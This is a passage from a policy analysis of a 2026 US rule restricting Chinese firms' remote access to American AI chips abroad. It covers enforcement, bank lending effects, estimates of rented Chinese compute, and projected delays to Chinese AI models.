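The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China itself, in violation of export controls. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published days before the announcement, suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. In the same week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to lead Megaspeed.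 (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.)

The old rules generally allowed Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies. The suspected crime was smuggling hardware. The case is therefore a better argument for the new licences in the five countries than for restricting remote access, although politicians have used it to argue for both.

It is more useful as evidence of how slowly enforcement works. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. In November 2026, about two years after the investigation opened, the two departments still spoke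 of criminal conduct that "may have occurred". BIS can't give that much attention to every data centre in five countries, and in this case it had unusual advantages, since one American company had supplied the chips and a friendly government helped with the inspections.

Staff and money may not have been the only limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If relations with Beijing can delay action against one company, they can also influence which licences BIS grants and how hard it looks for violations. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who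 had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the applications.

Inspections are also less useful against renting than against smuggling. An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare serial numbers with sales records, but can't see who is using the chips over the internet. Finding that out requires the operator's customer records, and the customer may be another cloud company with customers of its own. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025, Free Malaysia Today reports. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud provider, had taken over all the capacity set aside for Megaspeed. This removed a tenant under investigation, but it did not by itself settle who would use the chips, because Zenlayer, like Megaspeed, supplies computing power to others.

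BIS has passed most of this work to the industry. Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must all investigate their customers, including indirect ownership, and overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify the end users. This could work well against large, well-known companies. Alibaba can't easily hide behind a shell company when it wants tens of thousands of chips for years, and a provider that relies on Nvidia for its next generation of hardware has a lot to lose by helping it hide. It will be harder to catch smaller customers with hidden owners, resellers who don't ask questions, and chips that are physically moved after an inspection. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department has been stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That fits poorly with a rule that relies on private companies for most of the checking, because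 they need to know how BIS interprets its terms.

### Whether a court might stop it

Companies have few grounds for challenging the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that businesses usually use against federal agencies, so a challenger would have to argue that the rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond the powers Congress gave BIS. For the second argument, a challenger could quote Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act and told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. But for new shipments BIS is controlling the chips themselves, and it has long had power over where exported chips go and what buyers do with them.

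BIS has a weaker case for restricting services that existed before the rule. If a Malaysian data centre has rented the same chips to ByteDance since 2025 and continues to do so, it exports nothing and arguably changes neither the use nor the user. This may be why the only penalty BIS threatens for missing the February deadline is "future export restrictions", which matter only to operators that want more American chips. Most will want them, but an operator that doesn't, or whose Chinese tenant has paid for several years in advance, could let the deadline pass and see what BIS does.

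### What leakage does to the balance

The size of the leak can be put into the crossover model, with invented figures until better ones exist. Suppose that 25% of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad serves recommenders or falls below the threshold, that BIS licenses 20% of the rest, and that concealed customers keep 15% of what remains. The rule then removes

$$0.75 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.51,$$

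or about half. In the earlier example, these leaks would shrink the gap in Chinese computing power from 18% to 9%.

A half-effective rule might halve the harm to Chinese AI now without halving the help to Chinese chipmakers later, because fear of losing access can be enough to make companies look for domestic suppliers, as it was for YMTC. If domestic output still grew by 70% a year, the smaller gap would bring the crossover forward from five years to less than three. A half-effective rule that still frightens Chinese companies could therefore be worse for the United States than either a strict rule or none. How far this applies depends on how much fear the rule adds among companies that had already watched controls tighten for four years.

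### The loan freeze

The first visible effects have been on bank lending. Bloomberg reported on 25 November that lenders had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Faisal, the report counted four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) gives details of the loan to GMI Cloud, which planned to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Thailand.

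| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, among others | Banks delay the loan and seek stricter compliance terms |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reconsider taking part |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba, among others | One bank declines |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent (expected) | A private credit fund steps back |

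Bridge's loan makes up 85% of the total, and only part of it concerns the Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance and others, so the total overstates how much Chinese computing power is at stake. No one had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November. BIS set its threshold low enough that even the smallest of the four loans, GMI Cloud's $300 million, would exceed it. At $100,000 per installed chip, which is a high price, that loan would buy 3,000 B200s, about nine times the threshold.

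Lenders worry that a borrower will be unable to repay if it fails to get its chips or loses its main tenant. Some now refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has a US export licence. Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote a clause into the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it doesn't. These terms give private banks a reason to check customer lists that BIS lacks the staff to check. They also make the rule stricter in practice than its text, since a bank may turn down a project that BIS would have licensed.

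Some of this caution predates the rule. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) reported in January that at least nine bankers at global lenders were privately worried about deals that would give Chinese users remote access to American chips. Some banks might have withdrawn from such deals even without the rule. But the timing suggests that the rule caused the recent pause, and more than a dozen bankers told Bloomberg that their teams were waiting to learn how it would affect borrowers.

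The freeze delays financing for data centres that Chinese companies had expected to rent in 2027 and 2028, though they can keep using the chips they already rent at least until the February deadline. Bankers in Singapore expect financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. That is a large interruption for an industry where lending had grown from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, and it will also hurt customers with no connection to China. Washington may not be able to undo it quickly. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on 24 November that operators and lenders would probably remain cautious about new projects even if BIS withdrew the rule the next day.

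## Measuring how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad

Without the November rule, Chinese companies would probably have rented between 20% and 40% of their computing power abroad in 2027, with 30% as a reasonable middle value. The range is wide because nobody publishes the underlying numbers. BIS did not say how much computing power its rule affects (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026), and cloud companies rarely name their customers. Outsiders have to rely on leaked contracts, company filings and a good deal of guesswork.

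### Deals with a known number of chips

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a useful measure of computing power. The usual common unit is the H100 equivalent, which is a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes this unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* and puts the B200 at about 2.5 H100 equivalents. The rating used earlier for the legal threshold gives 2.3, because Nvidia sells faster and slower versions of the B200. The table uses 2.5 for every chip in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

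| Customer | Provider or place | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | 15,000 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,750 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,000 B200 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 25,300 | 63,250 |

All four deals are well over the legal threshold of about 330 B200s. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for the first, which comes to $80,000 per chip. INF Tech uses its chips to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers its 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems to underestimate what they can do. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic. INF Tech's chips could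 do the same amount of computing in about three weeks. However, V3 dates from December 2024, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run.

ByteDance's deal in Norway shows how easily a large customer can go unnoticed. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traces the deal to filings by Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing and was preparing to list its shares in the United States. One customer, a Singapore company called Spring, supplied 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. ByteDance owns Spring, but the filings did not mention ByteDance directly.

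According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), the Financial Times found that Nscale's deals with Chinese firms total about $3 billion, including the one for Tencent's GB300s. At $80,000 per chip, $3 billion would pay for 37,500 chips, or about 94,000 H100 equivalents, which is more than the table's total. This estimate is rough because prices depend on contract length. The GB300 count is also ambiguous because Nvidia sells the GB300 as a module with two processors, so Tencent's share would double if the newspaper's sources were counting modules.

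There are no public chip counts for the deals that probably matter most. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the Chinese start-up Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 chips in Thailand. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports his statement but gives no chip count.

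Computing power rented inside China should be counted separately from computing power rented abroad. Bloomberg obtained documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, someone smuggled the chips, and the November rule on foreign data centres doesn't affect them.

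### Estimates of the rented total

The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented by about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
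| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | 100% |

For the rented part, the analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, such as Oracle's in Johor, and to Chinese use of other American, European and Asian data centres. The analyst then used a multiplier to allow for undiscovered deals. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values at random from all these ranges many times and tallied the results. It shows how uncertain the total is only if the ranges are right. The four deals in the earlier table amount to only 6% of ChinaTalk's middle estimate, and some of them became public after ChinaTalk made it.

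A million H100 equivalents is at least physically plausible. It would take about 410,000 Blackwell chips, which would draw about 0.8 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each. Caijing cites a market researcher's finding that customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Johor alone, up from less than 0.4 at the end of 2023. Some of that capacity is still unbuilt, and much of it is presumably for customers who are not Chinese.

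*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the chips that leading American AI developers use, which left 11 million. After looking further at the smaller buyers, King estimated that about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese companies could rent that many only if they were the sole customers, so the upper bound is a poor guide to how much they do rent. The lower bound, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if those reports are accurate. But reporters miss deals, as ByteDance's in Norway suggests, so ChinaTalk's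 higher figure seems the better guess.

In a newer estimate, IFP puts rented compute at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's account, also gives IFP's forecast for 2027, which is 2.8 million rented out of a total of 8.8 million. IFP used these figures to argue for tighter limits on foreign cloud access, so a forecast of fast growth helps its case. Still, growth on this scale would be consistent with the contracts Tan describes, which already reserve much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for Chinese customers for five to seven years.

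### Chips inside China

IFP's total is much larger than ChinaTalk's mainly because it describes a later date. The rented amounts are almost the same, so nearly all the difference comes from chips inside China, which rise from 1.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate to 3.6 million in IFP's. Some of that increase may come from a different method rather than the later date, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to tell how much.

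Epoch AI's total for China, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, excludes both smuggled chips and rentals abroad, so it should be much lower than ChinaTalk's even if both are correct. Chinese officials reported 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. An H100 handles 16-bit numbers at half its 8-bit speed, so the official figure equals about 800,000 H100s. Data centre electricity figures are even less useful, since Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China but note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

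Legal imports are the easiest part to count, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 consists mostly of chips that Nvidia designed for China, including about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. The figure includes no H200s, but King reports that licences allow each customer up to 75,000 of them. A company that bought its full allowance would get twice as much computing power as Tencent's Japanese deal provides. ChinaTalk counts a chip when someone buys it, so stockpiled chips are already included in the other lines and don't have their own.

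Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells. Both give results of the same order of magnitude, but the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

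ChinaTalk's figure is lower partly because it assumes that a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were older H100s. Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells. News can also change these estimates substantially. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

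The case of Megaspeed shows how smuggled and rented chips can be confused. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly smuggled. If they were found in another Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, they would count as rented instead.

In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026): more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is 750,000 chips, or between 750,000 H100 equivalents (if all are H100s) and 1.9 million (if all are Blackwells). The firm's public evidence is a mismatch in trade records: China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan by value than Taiwan reports sending. Much of this mismatch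 is innocent, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. More suspiciously, servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

Even the largest of these smuggling figures would lower the rented share in ChinaTalk's table only from 36% to about 24%. The size of the rented pool matters more than the amount of smuggling.

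### A weak cross-check from demand

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, by a completely different method. A second analyst estimated how much computing China's AI services need and worked back to the number of chips. Serving users would keep 237,000 H100s running all the time. Because chips often wait for work, the analyst assumed that those serving users are busy 55% of the time, which gives 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. The last step assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment:

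$$\frac{431{,}000 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}.$$

The two analysts did not compare results until they had finished, so the match looks like strong confirmation. But the second calculation seems to count idle time twice. The 431,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work, and dividing by 20% adds them again. If only the chips actually running go into the sum, training contributes about 34,000 on average over the year and the total is

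$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}.$$

Even without this correction, the demand estimate falls from 5.6 million to 1.9 million as the last assumption rises from 10% to 30%, the analyst's own range. It can rule out a Chinese total of 20 million, but it can't help much in choosing between ChinaTalk's figure and IFP's.

### Renting inside the United States

Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much computing power Chinese customers rent in the United States. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King believes providers don't give the figure to the US government either. Chinese companies may also build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

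Even a small share would be a lot of chips. One percent of the 9 million H100 equivalents that King considers available for rent is 90,000, more than all four deals in the first table, and five percent is 450,000. Some of the 9 million are in American companies' data centres abroad, so not all of these chips would be on US soil. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute includes an allowance for data centres in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover, so the rule can't remove all of the compute in that estimate.

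### A low, middle and high value

The crossover model's input is the share of its computing power that China would have rented abroad without the rule. The average for 2027 is a sensible choice because the licence deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027. IFP's figures for 2026 and the end of 2027 average 1.9 million H100 equivalents rented and 4.8 million inside China. The low and high values for the rented amount can be 42% below and 75% above this average, the same proportions as ChinaTalk's range around its middle estimate.

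| | Rented (millions) | Inside China (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 4.8 | 19% |
| Middle | 1.9 | 4.8 | 28% |
| High | 3.3 | 4.8 | 41% |

These round to 20%, 30% and 40%. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider, since the amount inside China could also be wrong. A share far above 40% is hard to reconcile with *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. The paper finds that ending remote access, smuggling and H200 sales together would widen the American lead in computing power from six times to twelve times in 2027. Ending all three would therefore halve Chinese computing power, and renting is only one of them.

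Renting might also have grown more slowly than IFP expected even without the rule. A week before BIS acted, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia wanted its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. But Chinese companies rushed to reserve foreign capacity in early November because they feared new restrictions, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Contracts signed in that rush would make a late-November count overstate normal demand.

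The earlier crossover example assumed a rented share of 30%, which now looks about right, but it also assumed that Chinese-made chips supply half of China's computing power, which looks too high. ChinaTalk puts their share at 32%, and IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% in 2027, which leaves at most 35% for domestic ones. If domestic chips supply a third, the same increase in their growth adds less computing power, so the crossover comes later. With the other invented numbers unchanged and domestic output growing by 70% a year, the crossover moves from about five years to seven. It would come at about five years if the rented share were 20%, and at about nine if it were 40%.

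### Training and serving users

A ban on renting would affect training more than the 30% average suggests. Data centre workers told Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and serve users from data centres at home, because serving users is less demanding on the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained large models abroad. ChinaTalk argued in its supply estimate that long-distance delays probably make the rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training, but a reader of the article objected and seems to be right. Chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but the developer can be thousands of kilometres away.

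ChinaTalk's inventory allows a rough estimate of the rented share for training and for serving users. Chinese developers prefer powerful Nvidia chips for training. If we exclude domestic chips and H20s, rented chips make up about 60% of the rest. This is close to an upper limit, since some developers do train on Huawei's chips. The H20 is much better for serving users than its rating implies because it has so much memory, and ChinaTalk suggests it may even beat the H100. Counting each H20 as one H100 lowers the rented share to about 25%.

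A company can also move work between the two. ChinaTalk's demand estimate puts all Chinese training at 128,000 H100 equivalents, and the non-rented Nvidia and AMD chips in the 60% calculation come to about 690,000. By these figures, Chinese developers could bring all their training home if they accepted slower service for users. But the training figure is probably too low for 2026, because the analyst based it on DeepSeek V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters. Many of the chips in China are also scattered among small owners who bought them on the black market, and a developer can't easily combine those into one large cluster.

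### Chinese and foreign users

The rented total also includes computing for users outside China, which none of the estimates separates out. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of these users, and a data centre in Malaysia or Norway is a natural place to serve them. If ByteDance lost that capacity, part of the immediate harm would fall on its foreign business. It could serve those users from China instead, as DeepSeek already does for many of its foreign users, but that would take up chips that Chinese users or researchers need.

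Computing power that foreign companies rent to run Chinese models should not count as rented by Chinese firms. Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models, and anyone can run them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. If a Brazilian bank rents Nvidia chips to run Kimi K3, the limit on computing for Chinese companies doesn't apply, because the customer is Brazilian. Cutting off Moonshot's own rentals would make it harder to train the next Kimi, but foreign companies could keep using the current one.

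## Estimating how far a loss of computing power slows Chinese AI

If Chinese developers lost 18% of their computing power, as in the crossover example, their best models would probably arrive one to three months later. Losing half would probably delay them by three to ten months. Both estimates depend on how fast their computing power would otherwise have grown and on how easily they can follow American developers. Researchers and users would feel the shortage sooner.

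### What developers use their chips for

A language model first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This stage, called pretraining, usually takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a broken program, many times. Software checks which attempts worked, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing at this stage goes into generating the attempts. Developers also have existing models write practice problems and worked answers for new models to learn from. Producing and filtering this synthetic data also requires chips.

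Researchers also need chips for experiments, because they try new designs and data mixtures on smaller models before a large training run. Most ideas fail, and some that work in a small model stop working in a large one. A team with fewer chips tests fewer ideas and has less reason to trust the ones that seemed to work. Serving the finished model also takes chips for as long as people use it.

Rented clusters are hardest to replace in pretraining, which needs many fast chips in one place. Separate machines can generate reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data, so a developer could do much of that work on chips scattered around China.

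Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 20 to train its next model, 50 for experiments and data, and 30 to serve users. If it loses 30 units, it can still use 20 to train the next model by cutting its other uses from 80 units to 50. The next model comes out on time and looks about as good as planned. The model after that is worse than planned, because its design depends on experiments the developer had to skip.

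Moonshot showed part of this pattern before the November rule. It released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models so far, on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power. DeepSeek had done something similar with R1 in 2025. Comparing the best Chinese and American models in the rule's first year will therefore miss much of the harm the rule does to China.

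### Turning lost chips into months

As developers add training compute, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way. In simple form,

$$E(C) = E_0 + aC^{-b},$$

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *E*₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that researchers fit to experiments. Every doubling of *C* removes the same fraction of the removable error. If *b* is 0.05, for example, halving the computing power raises the removable error by about 3.5%.

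That percentage doesn't tell us much about what a model can do. It is more useful to ask how long normal growth takes to make up for the missing chips. If training compute doubles every *D* months and a developer loses a fraction *d* of it, the developer reaches any given amount of training compute later by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\frac{1}{1-d}.$$

With a doubling time of ten months, a 50% loss costs ten months and an 18% loss costs 10 × 0.286, or about three.

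*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every six to ten months. Chinese developers may be unable to match that pace, since IFP's forecast for China's total computing power implies a doubling about every 13 months. Slower growth makes the delay longer because replacing the lost computing power takes more time.

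| Assumed growth | Delay from an 18% loss (months) | Delay from a 50% loss (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute doubles every 6 months | 1.7 | 6 |
| Training compute doubles every 10 months | 2.9 | 10 |
| Training compute doubles every 13 months | 3.7 | 13 |
| Training compute doubles every 10 months, and methods get 2.5 times as efficient each year | 1.4 | 4.8 |

(The crossover example assumed growth of only 60% a year, which would stretch the delays to about 5 and 18 months. IFP's forecast is closer to 90%.)

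The 50% loss is roughly Rhodium's scenario in which rentals, smuggling and H200 sales all end. H200 sales may already be ending. Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping the chip to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The last row of the table allows for better methods, which get more out of each chip. Moonshot AI reports in its model card for *Kimi K3* that the model's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is the developer's own figure for one pair of models, but if efficiency rose at that rate regardless of chip supply, the delays would be about half as long.

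A developer's methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers find better methods through experiments, and developers short of chips cut experiments first. Suppose losing 50% of its chips slows the developer's efficiency gains by 30%. After a year, its methods are 1.9 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 2.5 times. Counting both chips and methods, its effective computing power is 62% below what it would have been, and after two years it is 71% below. The 30% is invented, and Chinese researchers can also use methods that others publish. Still, losing a fixed share of chips can produce a delay that grows every year.

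### How far behind Chinese models are now

The existing gap between US and Chinese models gives a rough check on these calculations. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability, and the company Artificial Analysis also ranks models on a combined index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) estimates from the models' answers how able each model is and how difficult each task is, as one might for students and questions in an exam.

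| Evaluator | Models | Gap behind the best US models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1 |

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. The GLM-5.2 figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. All these measurements predate the November rule and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out the same week.

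Eight months is a large gap on CAISI's scale. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The tests DeepSeek chose gave a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, so its estimate is probably better.

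The one-month gap for Kimi K3 is less certain. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and below only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, and probably six. Mowshowitz thought K3 did better on tests than in practical use.

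Part of this dispute is about how to measure the gap. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so an evaluator has to decide which American model to count from. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: the nearest American model above the Chinese one, the nearest below it, or smooth trend lines through both countries' results. Counting from the nearest model above gives the one-month gap for K3. Epoch AI's figures also depend on the method. Its four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to eight points on its index, but Epoch AI finds that the best models gain about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months.

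Release dates can also hide American progress. In April, Anthropic had a model that was better at hacking, Mythos Preview, but did not make it generally available. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, public releases make the gap look smaller than it is.

Percentage gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret, because a test on which every leading model scores close to 100% can't measure how far apart they are. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On one mathematics test that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Mythos Preview 100%. When CAISI had them rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%.

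### What the existing gap says about a further loss

Rhodium expects the United States to have about six times as much computing power as China in 2027. A sixfold lead is about 2.6 doublings, so at six to ten months per doubling, the delay formula predicts a gap of about 16 to 26 months. In 2026, Epoch AI and CAISI mostly found gaps of four to eight months. Chinese developers are therefore much closer to the American frontier than the formula predicts from their computing power.

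There are several plausible reasons. American companies use many of their chips to serve users and divide the rest among several leading developers, so no developer has the country's full advantage in computing power. Chinese companies can copy ideas that Americans have already shown to work and train their own models on American models' answers. Tests may also overstate how capable Chinese models are.

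If the same relation held for a further cut, each halving of Chinese computing power would delay Chinese AI by only 1.5 to 3 months, and an 18% loss would delay it by less than a month. These figures are probably too low, because the comparison between countries reflects differences in talent, money and other things as well as chips, and because following others still takes a minimum of computing power. The estimates of one to three months and three to ten months lie between the delays implied by this comparison and those implied by the slowest growth in the table.

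### What Chinese companies expect from the November rule

Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each new model needs a fixed amount of computing, a doubled interval means that Moonshot would lose about half its computing power. That is plausible for a company that relies on rented computing more than most companies do. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, and expects Kimi K4 in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all access to those chips.

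Under Moonshot's forecast, the interval between models doubles, so a developer falls another six months behind with each one. The delay formula gives a constant delay, which is more realistic after the first model or two because Moonshot would look for other chips or train a smaller model.

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a clearer example of a delay, though only part of it comes from chips. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at stopping Z.ai from training on their models' answers. Z.ai then aimed for the end of the year, and the source thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule would therefore account for perhaps one to three months of the delay, and the rest began before the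 rule.

In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, a company short of chips can still release a competitive model, and a count of releases would miss the larger model that Z.ai had to postpone.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power to work with, and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Lau's statement is better evidence than an anonymous forecast because executives can get into trouble for misleading investors, but he did not say how many months longer training would take.

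All of these are predictions made within ten days of the rule taking effect, when existing data centres still had until February to get licences. Companies also have reasons to misstate the rule's effects. A start-up may blame American rules for a model that was late for other reasons, or exaggerate its losses to get more help from Beijing. Another may understate its losses to reassure investors.

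### Efficient models and the need for chips

Critics of export controls often cite DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese developers can manage without many advanced chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched leading American models with fewer resources, and that the controls offer short-term relief at best.

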